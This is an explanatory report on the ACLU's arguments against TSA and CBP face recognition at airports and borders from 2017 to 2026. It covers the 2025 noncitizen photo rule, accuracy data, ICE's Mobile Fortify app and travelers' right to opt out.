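# The ACLU on TSA and CBP face recognition at airports and borders

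## The first boarding-gate cameras and Jay Stanley's forecast, 2017 to 2020

Two agencies of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use face recognition on air travelers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people who enter the country and keeps a record of those who leave. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks passengers' identities and searches them and their bags before they reach the gates. Face recognition is software that turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers, called a template, and measures how closely it resembles other templates. The agencies often call it facial comparison or facial matching.

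The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has litigated and lobbied for constitutional rights since 1920, has opposed or tried to limit both programs since 2017. Much of its public argument comes from Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst in its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project. In his early writing, from August 2017 to February 2020, Stanley worried mostly about what the cameras would lead to.

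CBP's program grew out of a 1996 law requiring the government to match foreign nationals' arrivals with their departures to find people who overstay their visas. Later laws called for a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or a face. CBP has taken fingerprints and photographs at entry since 2004, but collecting them at exit was harder because American airports have no passport control for people leaving. From 2004 to 2007 DHS tried fingerprint kiosks near the gates, which travelers had to find for themselves. In June 2016 CBP put a camera between the boarding-pass reader and the aircraft on a single route from Atlanta. A year later it was expanding the system under the name Traveler Verification Service (TVS), and by May 2020 TVS had reached at least one gate at each of 27 airports.

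### How a boarding gate matches a face

Before an international flight leaves, the airline sends CBP its passenger list. CBP looks up each name in government files and collects photographs from passports, visas, earlier border inspections and what its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) calls "other DHS encounters," which can include arrests and immigration records. Software turns the photographs into templates, which form the gallery for that flight. The Traveler Verification Service (TVS) has the gallery ready six hours before the flight and updates it as passengers are added, according to a September 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. At the gate, GAO reports, each passenger stands before a camera, which the airline or airport has usually bought. TVS compares the new photograph with the gallery,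 and the gate agent sees a light showing whether there is a match. If repeated attempts fail, the agent compares the passenger with the passport by eye.

For a noncitizen, a match changes the departure record from "reported" (by the airline) to "confirmed." Under the 2018 rules, CBP deletes a citizen's photograph within 12 hours but keeps most noncitizens' photographs for up to 14 days in one system and for much longer in IDENT, the main DHS database of fingerprints and faces. The basic design has lasted, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the gallery in nearly the same words.

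### Errors, and why the size of the gallery matters

One-to-one matching compares a live photograph with one reference picture, such as the one in the traveler's passport. One-to-many matching compares it with every picture in a gallery to identify the person. TVS can do both, but at the gate it normally uses one-to-many matching, which is why a passenger can board without showing a passport.

Either way, the software produces a similarity score, and somebody has to choose the lowest score that counts as a match. A false non-match occurs when the right person scores below that threshold, and a false match occurs when a stranger reaches it.

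John Wagner, the CBP official in charge of the program, told privacy advocates in August 2017 that tests had found a false non-match rate of 4%, as Stanley reported in *What's Wrong With Airport Face Recognition?* (2017). At that rate, the machine would fail to recognize about 8 passengers on a flight of 200, and an agent or officer would have to check them by hand.

False matches become more likely as the gallery grows, because every extra picture is another chance to make one. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is p and the gallery holds N pictures of other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to p × N when that product is small. Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million. With a gallery of 200, the chance is about 0.02%, or one search in 5,000. With a gallery of 200 million, a single search would return about 200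 false matches, so software that works well at a gate could be useless, or dangerous, when used to search a national database.

Real systems use different thresholds for the two jobs. Operators can require a higher score when the gallery is larger, which reduces false matches but increases misses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has measured that increase. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated the boarding of 567 flights with 420 passengers each, then repeated the simulation with a gallery of 42,000, roughly what a central security checkpoint might need. They set thresholds so that only one in 3,333 searches for a person absent from the gallery would return a match. With one stored photograph per traveler, the algorithm that did best on the small galleries missed 0.13% of travelers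 there and 0.61% in the large one. A 2018 algorithm from NEC, the company that supplies CBP's software, missed 1.29% and 1.78%. The researchers equate their false-match setting with about one mismatch per eight flights, but that calculation assumes every passenger is absent from the gallery, when very few are.

These are laboratory results, and NIST cautioned that the study did not examine cameras. At real gates, the cameras were the weak point. In a 2019 field test that GAO reviewed, TVS correctly matched 98% of travelers' photographs and falsely accepted 0.0092%, well within its targets. But the gates photographed only about 80% of the passengers they were supposed to, against a requirement of 97%. Cameras broke down, and hurried agents waved through families and people in wheelchairs. On one flight the auditors watched, bad lighting and camera trouble left about a quarter of the passengers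 unmatched. By 2020, Stanley's 2017 complaint that the software was too unreliable to build a program on was much weaker.

### What Stanley objected to in 2017 and 2018

His other complaints have held up better. Congress had told DHS to collect a biometric from departing noncitizens without saying which one, and Stanley thought CBP had chosen badly. He wrote that face recognition, along with iris recognition, is "the most dangerous biometric" from a privacy standpoint. Fingerprinting requires the person's hand, whereas a camera on a sidewalk can scan thousands of people an hour without their knowledge. Wagner had told him that CBP preferred faces partly because of the "optics of us taking fingerprints from people." Stanley answered that fingerprints look bad because police use them to track and identify suspects, and that CBP was using photographs to track and identify people too. CBP agreed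 on the technical point, writing in 2018 that cameras can capture faces "at a distance, covertly, and without consent."

Stanley also argued that posing for a camera at the gate would get people used to face scans at checkpoints in general. Metal detectors had already moved from airports to stadiums, government buildings and some high schools.

Stanley quoted Harrison Rudolph of Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology, who counted at least nine biometric exit bills that Congress had passed, all aimed at foreign nationals. CBP scanned citizens anyway, unless they declined. Wagner (2020) defended the practice for the agency in testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee, arguing that officers must establish who is a citizen before they can apply immigration law, and so must check that a passport belongs to the person holding it. That is a fair argument for checking passports, but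 it doesn't show that Congress ever decided to have software scan citizens leaving the country, and on that narrower question Stanley has the stronger argument.

Stanley also thought the cameras were unnecessary, since the government already knew from passenger lists who had left. His view got some support in December 2019, when the DHS official who reviews tests of major purchases found that the exit cameras gave CBP's airport operations no clear, measurable benefit. According to GAO, that finding would normally have led to a rating of "not operationally effective." But because confirming departures improves data on overstays, the official created a new rating, "potential to be operationally effective."

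CBP's best counterexample is the impostor who travels on someone else's genuine passport. At airports, CBP had caught seven impostors among more than 16 million arriving travelers by the end of 2019. At pedestrian crossings on the southern border, where it was testing the same software, it caught 215 among about 4.4 million. These figures support cameras at land crossings much more than cameras at departure gates.

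Near the end of the 2017 post Stanley gave up a good deal of ground. A face recognition camera on a street can tell its operator what a person looks like, who the person is, and where and when the person was there. At an international departure gate CBP already has all of this, because it holds the passenger list and a photograph of nearly everyone on it. So the scan itself costs the traveler little privacy. What worried Stanley was the precedent, which he called probably the biggest step yet toward widespread use of face recognition for tracking and control. (The concession fits citizens better than noncitizens. In November 2018 CBP announced that it would send noncitizens' gate photographs to IDENT, partly to have fresher pictures for later matching, and those are pictures the government did not have before.)

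TSA's *Biometrics Roadmap* (2018), published that fall, set four goals: to work with CBP on international travelers, to use biometrics for members of PreCheck (its program of lighter screening for people who pass a background check), to extend biometrics to other domestic travelers, and to build the infrastructure needed. Stanley thought it read like a parody of slippery-slope warnings. His reply, *How the TSA’s Facial Recognition Plan Will Go Far Beyond the Airport* (2018), also contains a separate argument about security.

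According to this argument, after September 11 the government stopped relying only on physical screening, which aims to keep weapons off aircraft no matter who carries them, and began sorting passengers by risk. TSA can't judge risk from a name alone, so it has to collect more information about each person, with no obvious point at which it has enough. Attacks on aircraft are too rare for it to learn which information matters. An inspector can test screeners by hiding dummy weapons in bags and counting how many they find, and a bank soon finds out which of the charges it flagged were fraudulent, but TSA has no comparable way to discover whether it is giving lighter screening to the right people.

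This is a good argument against risk scoring. It is weaker against cameras, because anyone can test whether software matches a face to the right passport, and NIST does. It also doesn't address someone the government already has good reason to fear who is flying under another name. But face recognition and risk scoring are hard to separate. A face match confirms that the passenger is the person TSA vetted, so it is about as useful as the vetting. TSA also anticipated using faces to call up the pre-screening information that helps determine how closely officers search someone.

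### The seven steps

In February 2020 Stanley turned the worry about precedent into a sequence. The steps he predicted in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection’s Airport Face Recognition Program* (2020) are these:

1. The system at the boarding gates becomes entrenched.
2. It spreads to TSA checkpoints. CBP and TSA were already trying this with passengers on certain international flights, which meant searching the galleries of many flights at once.
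3. TSA extends it to more travelers and eventually to all. New ID-reading machines, then on trial in Las Vegas, would begin with one-to-one matching. Stanley granted that such a machine could store nothing and raise few privacy issues, but he expected TSA to move people on to one-to-many searches.
4. The scans become mandatory, for citizens as well.
5. The agencies add watchlist checks. CBP had said in 2018 that it planned to run some passengers' photographs, at first only foreigners', against an IDENT list of suspected terrorists, criminals and immigration violators. Stanley foresaw routine arrests at checkpoints, and then pressure to look for parole violators and "deadbeat dads."
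6. Government face recognition joins up with the airlines' own. Delta was already sending photographs from check-in and bag-drop kiosks to CBP's matching service.
7. Face recognition spreads beyond the airport.

A shorter version posted by the ACLU of Florida has five steps and leaves out the entrenchment and the airlines. The airlines belong in the forecast, though, because they wanted faster boarding and CBP wanted exit checks without paying for all the equipment and staff. *The nightmare of airport facial recognition* (2020), from the website Papers, Please!, also puts this shared interest at the center of the problem.

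CBP replied that none of this described its program. Wagner had been saying so since at least his interview in Nextgov's *CBP’s Airport Facial Recognition ‘Is Not a Surveillance Program’* (2019). That July he told Congress that CBP compared the photographs only with a small gallery, according to FCW's *CBP defends facial recognition programs to Congress* (2019). In February 2020 he added that CBP hid no cameras, took nothing from closed-circuit television, and used face matching only where somebody already checked identity. He said travelers knew about the photograph and could decline it.

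This is mostly right as a description of the gates in 2020, and Stanley did not really deny it. He replied that CBP was still photographing the general public en masse, and that noncitizens had no choice. Some of CBP's own statements are also hard to reconcile with the reassurance. In the same testimony, Wagner said that CBP forwards foreign nationals' pictures to IDENT "for future law enforcement purposes," and that it had wanted a system that could expand beyond biometric exit. In 2018, CBP had written that it was moving toward cameras that people need not face directly, and that travelers might then not know they were being photographed.

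### How much the forecast had behind it

TSA's published plans supported Stanley's slippery-slope argument. TSA intended to bring face recognition to its checkpoints and then to domestic travelers, in roughly the order he gave. The roadmap's diagram of future checkpoints, which TSA labeled "notional," even shows ordinary passengers moving from ID cards to one-to-one matching and then to one-to-many. Stanley also explained why expansion was likely, because once the cameras and galleries exist, each new use costs little, and some other agency will always have a serious problem that they might help with.

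Stanley's forecast also doesn't depend on all seven steps happening. Mandatory scans would be bad in his view even without watchlist checks, and stadiums could adopt face recognition even if TSA never required it. If the forecast did depend on every step, it would be unlikely to come true, since seven steps with an independent 80% chance each have only about a 21% chance of all happening.

Stanley had less evidence for the later items on his list. To argue that face recognition would become compulsory, he relied mainly on TSA's body scanners, which the agency called voluntary while they were controversial and later, by his account, quietly made mandatory. In fact, TSA gave itself the power in December 2015 to require the scanner only for some passengers, and most could still ask for a pat-down. That is a precedent for taking back a promise, but not for abolishing the choice altogether. CBP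 had considered requiring photographs of citizens and backed away in December 2019 after an outcry, while going ahead with a rule for noncitizens. Stanley thought the retreat was temporary, but it could as easily be a sign that public pressure works and could keep face recognition from becoming compulsory for citizens.

Stanley's evidence for watchlist checks included CBP's stated plan for foreigners, but his claim that the FBI and CIA already wanted to use TSA checkpoints rested on what unnamed people had told him. He also passed over TSA's promise in the roadmap to restrict biometrics to transportation security unless people opted into other uses. The promise was weak protection, because an agency can revise a principle in a strategy document whenever it likes, but it was evidence against his forecast and he should have addressed it.

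The last step in the forecast, the spread of face recognition from airports to everyday life, has the least support. Bag searches started at airports in response to the hijackings of the 1960s and 1970s and later appeared in offices, schools, museums and stadiums, but airports weren't necessarily the cause, since the people running those places had their own fears about bombs and guns. The causal claim is even harder to support for face recognition, because police departments and phone makers had adopted it without waiting for TSA. Stanley gave no dates or probabilities for any of the steps and didn't say what would show the forecast was wrong.

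## The dispute over CBP's rule on photographing noncitizens, 2020 to 2026

On January 9, 2020, the ACLU requested records from DHS, CBP, TSA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. In March, the ACLU and its New York affiliate sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The ACLU (2020) wanted the agencies' contracts with airlines and airports, their policies on collecting and keeping face data, and any analyses of how well the technology worked. In its complaint, the ACLU (2020) also said the public knew too little about why CBP had backed away from photographing citizens.

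TSA handed over records in four batches between July and October 2020, according to the ACLU's *DHS Face Surveillance FOIA Database* (2020). The most useful was a December 2018 security amendment in which TSA allowed an airline to identify passengers at its bag drop with TVS, the matching service CBP had built for the gates. Stanley had already written that Delta was sending bag-drop photographs to CBP, and the amendment confirmed that TSA had formally approved the practice. This use went beyond the record of departures Congress had asked for, since checking in luggage is the airline's business. As of its last update in November 2020, the ACLU's page on the lawsuit reported no outcome.

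### From proposal to rule

That same month DHS proposed to make the exit cameras permanent. Its regulations allowed CBP to collect biometrics from departing noncitizens only in pilot programs, at land crossings and up to 15 airports and seaports. They exempted children under 14, people over 79, diplomats and some Canadians. DHS wanted to remove the limits on location and let CBP photograph the exempt groups.

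The ACLU, seven of its affiliates and eight other groups objected to the proposal on December 21 in the ACLU's *Comment of Civil Society Organizations in Opposition to 85 Fed. Reg. 74162* (2020). When the Biden administration reopened the comment period in February 2021, the ACLU (2021) and 22 other signers asked the new Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, to withdraw the proposal and suspend face recognition of travelers. He did neither, and DHS left the proposal pending for more than four years. It adopted the rule without substantive change on October 27, 2025, although most of the 320 comments it received opposed the proposal.

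The final rule, published by U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2025), took effect on December 26, 2025. CBP may now photograph any noncitizen, including permanent residents, who enters or leaves the country, by any route and at any age. Anyone who refuses may be found inadmissible or in violation of their immigration status. The old exemptions still apply to fingerprints, but DHS replaced "other specified biometric identifiers" with "other biometrics." The coalition had warned that the new wording might one day include DNA. DHS answered that it wanted flexibility as technology advanced, and that any collection would follow U.S. law.

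Citizens may decline to be photographed, though some have had trouble doing so. DHS wrote that it has no plans "at this time" to require them to be photographed.

By October 2025, CBP was using face matching for all commercial air and sea arrivals and for pedestrians entering by land, but for departures only at selected airports. It had planned to cover 97% of air departures by 2024, and now expects to finish the rollout at commercial airports and seaports within three to five years.

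### Whether Congress authorized face templates

The coalition's main legal argument was that Congress had ordered a biometric exit system without ever authorizing face recognition. The argument runs through four laws:

- In 1996 Congress required an electronic system to match arrivals with departures, with no mention of biometrics.
- In the Patriot Act of 2001 it told officials to focus on "biometric technology," and in a related passage asked for a study of a "biometric identifier (fingerprint) scanning system."
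- In 2004 it required "biometric exit data." This is the law DHS chiefly relies on, and DHS did not test face recognition on travelers until about a decade later.
- In 2018, in a section headed "Biometrics expansion" (6 U.S.C. 1118), it ordered a report on error rates by race, sex and age and on the effects on privacy. It added that nothing in the section allowed CBP to collect biometrics beyond what earlier laws, chiefly the 2004 one, had authorized.

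The coalition inferred from the 2001 parenthesis that Congress equated biometrics with fingerprints. It inferred from the 2018 law that face recognition must be an expansion, since otherwise the limiting sentence would be superfluous. It also distinguished a photograph, which officials have long taken at the border, from the template that software makes from it. DHS had made a similar distinction in 2015, when it announced a test collecting "facial and iris images" in addition to photographs.

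The inference from 2001 is weak. If "biometric identifier" already meant a fingerprint, Congress had no need to add the word in parentheses. A footnote in the coalition's own comment weakens the inference further. It quotes the 1996 law as calling for border-crossing cards with a biometric identifier "such as the fingerprint or handprint," which suggests that the category has other members. The limiting sentence of 2018 still has a purpose on DHS's reading, because it stops CBP from treating an order to write a report as permission to collect something new.

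The 2018 law does help the ACLU in another way, because in it Congress asked basic questions about face recognition, under the heading of expansion, 14 years after it had supposedly authorized the technology. DHS did not address this in its reply. It quoted the limiting sentence, denied exceeding it, referred readers back to the proposal, and cited its general power to take evidence about anyone's right to enter or stay in the country. The coalition had already argued that such a general power can't justify such an intrusive method.

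DHS probably has the better reading of the word "biometric," but that reading allows it to use face recognition without requiring it to. DHS calls the program "congressionally mandated," but the mandate is for a biometric record of departures, so DHS still has to justify choosing face recognition.

(The coalition had a procedural objection as well. A federal court had found that Chad Wolf, the acting secretary who issued the proposal, held office unlawfully. DHS replied that a proposal changes nothing by itself, and a different leadership issued the final rule.)

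### Accuracy in 2020 and in 2025

Much of the coalition's evidence on accuracy was good in December 2020 but is now dated. The coalition cited NIST's December 2019 finding that some algorithms misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men, the GAO figures on unmatched and unphotographed passengers, and a 2018 inspector general's report that CBP had failed to match 15% of passengers in one pilot. CBP's internal analysis had found negligible differences between groups, but CBP had no data on travelers' race.

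DHS now puts the system's true acceptance rate at 98% or better and its false acceptance rate at 0.02%. Both figures come from CBP's own analysis and are within its targets. DHS also relies on NIST's tests, in which some identification algorithms showed no detectable difference between demographic groups in false matches. In the most recent round, CBP's supplier ranked in the top five in most categories, including with galleries much larger than CBP's. NIST tested the supplier's technology in a laboratory, which isn't quite the same as testing the system at the gates.

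The hundredfold gap was in false matches, but a traveler who misses a flight or faces extra questions at the gate has usually suffered a false non-match. NIST found that false non-matches were usually rare for the more accurate algorithms, with smaller differences between groups. The 2019 figure was therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an honest passenger at a gate with a good algorithm, though it is much more useful for judging the danger of searching a large database for a stranger.

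DHS's answer leaves two gaps. First, CBP still doesn't record race and uses citizenship as a stand-in, which can't reveal a difference between Black and white travelers from the same country. Second, DHS's replies contain no newer figure than 2019's for passengers whom no camera photographed, who were the biggest problem at the gates that year. DHS did mention such passengers when it corrected a commenter who had calculated the share of missed travelers by subtraction. It quoted NIST's sound warning that this calculation leaves out people who weren't photographed.

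Ashley Gorski, the ACLU attorney who handled the comment, wrote in *CBP's Plan to Expand Face Surveillance at Airports* (2020) that face recognition didn't work well and would be a nightmare for privacy even if it did. The accuracy objection is now much weaker at airport gates, but the privacy objection gets stronger as the software improves, because an accurate system is better at tracking people.

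### What the cameras are for

DHS estimates that the program will cost between $993 million and $1.3 billion from 2017 to 2029, depending on the discount rate, and save $406 million to $578 million, mostly in travelers' and officers' time. That leaves a net cost of $587 million to $722 million. DHS also lists better national security and better detection of overstays as benefits, but doesn't put a dollar value on either. It lists "perceived privacy loss" as a cost it couldn't quantify. The coalition had objected to that wording when it appeared in the proposal, arguing that the loss is real whether or not travelers perceive it.

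Unquantified benefits can still be large, and preventing one attack would be worth the cost of many cameras. But DHS's own test director had found in 2019 that the exit cameras did not clearly benefit airport operations. The coalition quoted GAO's explanation that CBP officers usually aren't at the gate and that the alerts they received when a passenger didn't match contained nothing they could act on. CBP conceded that the system's primary purpose was to confirm identities and meet the statutory requirement, not to help officers enforce the law.

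As further evidence, DHS said in 2025 that the exit pilots had let CBP document hundreds of people who were in the country without having been admitted, and that face matching had caught 2,000 impostors at land ports and airports. DHS did not separate airports from land crossings, or arrivals from departures. Nearly all the impostors CBP had caught by 2019 were at land crossings, so the total is weak evidence that face matching catches impostors at airport gates.

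The coalition asked why CBP couldn't use fingerprints, which pose less risk of covert tracking. DHS had said they were slower and more expensive, but not by how much. In its 2025 reply, DHS again gave no figures for either, but explained that passports usually contain a photograph and no fingerprints, and that CBP often, but not always, has prints from a traveler's arrival. To show that no biometric is perfect, DHS also cited a 2004 NIST test in which the best fingerprint system was 99.9% accurate with four or more fingers. That result is hardly evidence against fingerprints, though it isn't directly comparable with CBP's 98% for faces.

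Some commenters had proposed a milder change: keep face recognition, but match each traveler only with the photograph in the passport's chip. CBP already does this with some pedestrians at land crossings. DHS objected that airlines would have to buy chip readers and collect more information to send to CBP, and that boarding would slow down. These objections are reasonable from an airline's point of view, but they mean that DHS rejected a system with no gallery largely because of cost and speed.

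### What happens to the photographs

The coalition's longest-lasting objection concerned what DHS does with the photographs after taking them. DHS stores noncitizens' photographs in its IDENT database, which keeps some records for up to 75 years. Other federal agencies and foreign partners can search the database with DHS approval. The coalition warned that ICE agents could use CBP's face data in later encounters with travelers.

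DHS answered, much as Wagner had, that biometric exit "is not a surveillance program." That is a fair description of taking the pictures, but the coalition was also asking how they could be used afterward. Replying to complaints about the words "other lawful purposes" in the rule, DHS conceded that data from the entry-exit system may support other lawful enforcement for as long as DHS keeps it. DHS also stressed that nobody can turn a template back into a face, but that gives little protection when IDENT holds the photograph and software can make a new template from it.

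CBP's record on securing travelers' photographs is mixed. In 2019 a breach exposed about 184,000 images from a CBP face recognition pilot, and at least 19 reached the dark web. DHS says it has since strengthened its defenses. GAO found in 2020 that CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners for compliance with its privacy rules, which forbid partners to keep the photographs. By 2025 CBP had completed 14 assessments of its partners and found no violations of that ban.

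The rule keeps the 12-hour limit on storing citizens' photographs. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ties the limit to a records schedule approved by the National Archives, which is more binding than a press statement but less binding than a statute. The rule's discussion of data security includes an exception for citizens in Global Entry, CBP's program of faster entry for travelers who have passed a background check. CBP sends their photographs to IDENT.

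### Mobile Fortify

DHS was still working on the rule in the spring of 2025 when it gave immigration agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns a name, date of birth and other records. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, based on leaked ICE emails, revealed that the app matches faces using the CBP system that ordinarily photographs people entering and leaving the country. The coalition's warning about ICE described this more closely than any of Stanley's seven steps.

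Stanley wrote in November 2025 that the app drew on 200 million images. The gallery for a flight has only a few hundred, so false matches are a much greater danger with the app unless DHS sets a far stricter threshold. Stanley could not find out which algorithm the app used or whether anyone was tracking its errors. Photos taken on the street are also likely to be worse than those taken at a gate. He cited a 2025 NIST study in which even border cameras took photos with tilted heads, low contrast and poor resolution.

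Errors matter more if agents treat a match as proof. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials told him that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of status, which an officer could favor over a birth certificate. Stanley added the caveat "if true" to this account. A 2023 DHS policy forbade using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. DHS removed the policy from its website early in the second Trump administration, and Stanley did not know whether it still applied.

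Stanley also argued that scanning a face on the street should follow the same rules as taking a fingerprint. In a recent ACLU case, a court had ruled that police can't take fingerprints during a brief stop, even with reasonable suspicion. The comparison is plausible but unsettled, because faces, unlike fingerprints, are visible in public and anyone may photograph them.

The complaint about Congress is much stronger for the app than it was for the airport gates. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said Congress had never authorized DHS to use face recognition in this way, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance*. Laws about recording arrivals and departures don't obviously cover a person walking down a street in Chicago. DHS says the app is meant to "determine or verify" the identity of people its officers have stopped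 or detained, as quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, a summary of reporting by WIRED. The replies in the 2025 rule never mention the app. Their closest thing to a legal defense of it is the passage on other lawful enforcement, which might justify reusing a foreign visitor's border photograph but doesn't explain why an agent may scan a citizen.

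The leaked emails are good evidence that ICE is reusing CBP's matching service and photographs the government already held. Stanley argued that only agency policy protects the gate photographs of citizens, which CBP says it deletes. He didn't claim that the app uses them, and the emails don't show that it does. Noncitizens are worse off, since CBP sends their gate photographs to IDENT, which Stanley lists among the databases the app reportedly reaches. By the same reasoning, citizens in Global Entry are worse off too. Deleting other citizens' gate photographs does little to stop the government from recognizing those citizens, because it still has their passport photographs.

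The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2025), reported that DHS's own privacy analysis allows no opt-out when agents take pictures with the app and provides for keeping the data for 15 years, even for citizens. By comparison, a gate camera's photograph of a citizen is kept for up to 12 hours.

In November 2025, a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025) repeated senators' earlier demand that ICE stop using the app, and a coalition led by EPIC (2025) wrote to DHS's chief privacy officer. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on January 12, 2026 over its immigration campaign in the area. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, their complaint describes the app's stored data as effectively a biometric registry of people inside the country. Ten days after the suit was filed, Rivera, Markoff and colleagues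 (2026) reported in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* that Border Patrol agents had scanned teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois. The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago was still open in mid-2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

Meanwhile, the use of face recognition in immigration enforcement kept growing. WIRED cited an estimate that ICE had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes agents also using it in the Minnesota enforcement campaign of early 2026. CBP had released a separate face recognition app for state and local police in November 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.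 By June 2026, ICE was planning to offer its technology to thousands of local officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

In July 2026, three people who had watched immigration agents at work sued DHS, alleging that it had illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership in its trusted-traveler programs, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). If they are right, DHS has also used its agents' street recordings to decide how people are treated at the airport.

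## TSA's checkpoint cameras and the right to refuse, 2018 to 2026

CBP photographs people who cross the border, but TSA's cameras reach many more people, including those who never leave the country. TSA expected more than 3 million people at its checkpoints on each of two days around the Juneteenth weekend in 2026, according to ABC News' *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time* (2026). TSA uses two face recognition systems at checkpoints, and the ACLU's arguments apply to them differently.

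### CAT-2 and Touchless ID

At the ID check, most passengers use a Credential Authentication Technology machine called the CAT-2. The passenger inserts a driver's license or passport, and the machine checks that it is genuine and reads its photograph. A camera then photographs the passenger, and software compares the two pictures. This one-to-one matching needs no gallery of stored photographs, because the ID supplies the reference photograph. *TSA testing facial recognition technology, prompting privacy concerns* quotes TSA's Jason Lim as saying, "So there is no back-end database of photos."

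Touchless ID is for PreCheck members who sign up through an airline and add their passport details to their profile. In a dedicated lane they show only their faces, though TSA tells them to carry a physical ID. The camera sends each picture to CBP's TVS, which searches a gallery for the traveler, as it does at boarding gates. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of AI, describes a gallery covering a whole day's travelers at the airport. Such a gallery can be much larger than one for a single flight, which creates more chances of a false match.

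Most of the dispute about consent concerns CAT-2, because it photographs adults who don't object in time, while Touchless ID is used for people who asked for it in advance.

### From Las Vegas to about 350 airports

TSA began testing biometrics for identity checks in 2015. It tried CBP's matching technology at New York's Kennedy airport in October 2017 and ran further tests in Los Angeles and Atlanta, according to Axios' *TSA launches new facial recognition test in Vegas airport* (2019). The Las Vegas trial in 2019 added face recognition to the ID-reading machine.

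Stanley responded on August 27, 2019, in the ACLU's *TSA Testing Face Recognition at Security Entrances*. TSA was using only volunteers and had promised to delete their data within 180 days, so he focused on the rules that would follow the test. He asked whether passengers would be able to opt out, and whether TSA would keep their pictures to improve its algorithms or run them against watchlists. He expected TSA to replace human document checkers with machines if the system worked, and he thought cheap automated ID checks would then spread inside airports and elsewhere.

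In 2020, Stanley conceded that a system would raise few privacy issues if it matched one-to-one and stored nothing. CAT-2 comes fairly close to that. TSA says the machine normally deletes the photograph and other data as soon as it has verified the traveler. TSA does keep photographs for a time during occasional accuracy tests, which are announced by signs. In 2026, the DHS Inspector General also reported a security lapse in which the machine's vendor had extracted images of travelers' IDs without TSA's knowledge. Stanley's remaining objections are about what TSA does next and whether people can really say no.

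The system was at 16 airports in 2023, and a TSA spokesperson soon told Thrifty Traveler it was at 25. It later reached 84, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Rolls Out Facial Recognition at 84 Airports, Raising Privacy Concerns*. By April 2025 TSA had more than 2,100 face-matching CAT-2 machines at more than 250 airports and planned to reach more than 400. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026) found that TSA's fact sheet now gives a figure of about 350 airports, but the fact sheet is undated and the figure may include CAT-2 machines that don't yet match faces.

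Touchless ID is a much smaller program, though it has lately grown faster. TSA started it with Delta in Atlanta in 2021. It was at 10 airports in spring 2025, 22 in January 2026, and 65 by November 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted five participating airlines in January 2026. Van der Velde found a travelers' guide that gave 65 as the number of airports with CAT-2, the default camera. The actual number is about five times as high.

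TSA has also begun to automate the ID check. In August 2025 it announced electronic gates in Atlanta, run by the private company CLEAR, that compare a traveler's face with an ID and boarding pass "without the need for a human operator" (TSA, 2025). By June 2026 passengers in PreCheck or Touchless ID could use another type of gate at the Charlotte, Los Angeles and Reagan National airports, where they insert an ID and walk through a turnstile. TSA told ABC News that it moves the officers from those ID desks to other parts of the checkpoint. In September *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported more new biometric gates.

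This is a small version of what Stanley predicted in 2019. It also matters for consent, because passengers now decline the photograph by telling an officer. If TSA ever put gates in every lane, the right to decline would depend on TSA keeping a staffed desk open for passengers who refuse.

### What it takes to be able to refuse

The ACLU argues that a right to decline means little to someone who hasn't heard of it or expects trouble for using it. An agency that grants the right by policy can also remove it by changing the policy. Stanley wrote in 2020 that there were many reports of people who tried to decline CBP's scans and were told they couldn't, or faced some consequence for trying.

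Shaw Drake, an ACLU lawyer, crossed from Mexico into El Paso on November 25, 2019. Signs at the crossing said that citizens could choose "alternative procedures." Drake handed over a U.S. passport card and asked repeatedly to opt out, but the officer took the picture anyway and claimed not to know about the signs. Drake described the encounter in *A Border Officer Told Me I Couldn't Opt Out*, which the ACLU published on December 5. A day earlier, CBP (2019) had publicly repeated that citizens could opt out by notifying an officer or airline representative.

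A single encounter can't show how often this happens. CBP had announced the technology's arrival at that crossing only three days earlier, so poor training is a likely explanation. But Drake knew the rule, told the officer, and still lost the argument, and most travelers are in a weaker position.

EPIC (2020) obtained CBP's operating procedure through a lawsuit. Under that procedure, if a citizen opts out of face recognition, CBP inspects their passport instead. EPIC had sued because, by its account, CBP kept rewriting its public instructions in ways that made opting out harder.

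GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) also reported that CBP's privacy notices were not always current or available where the cameras were running. GAO looked at signs at airport gates, checked CBP's websites and called its information line. Some signs were outdated, missing or obscured, according to VentureBeat, and one operator didn't know which locations had the technology. CBP's websites still listed the wrong locations in June 2020, a month after GAO had raised the matter with its leadership. These were spot checks, so they don't give a national rate of missing signs. By July 2022, CBP had completed its notices but was still distributing new signs, according to a GAO follow-up.

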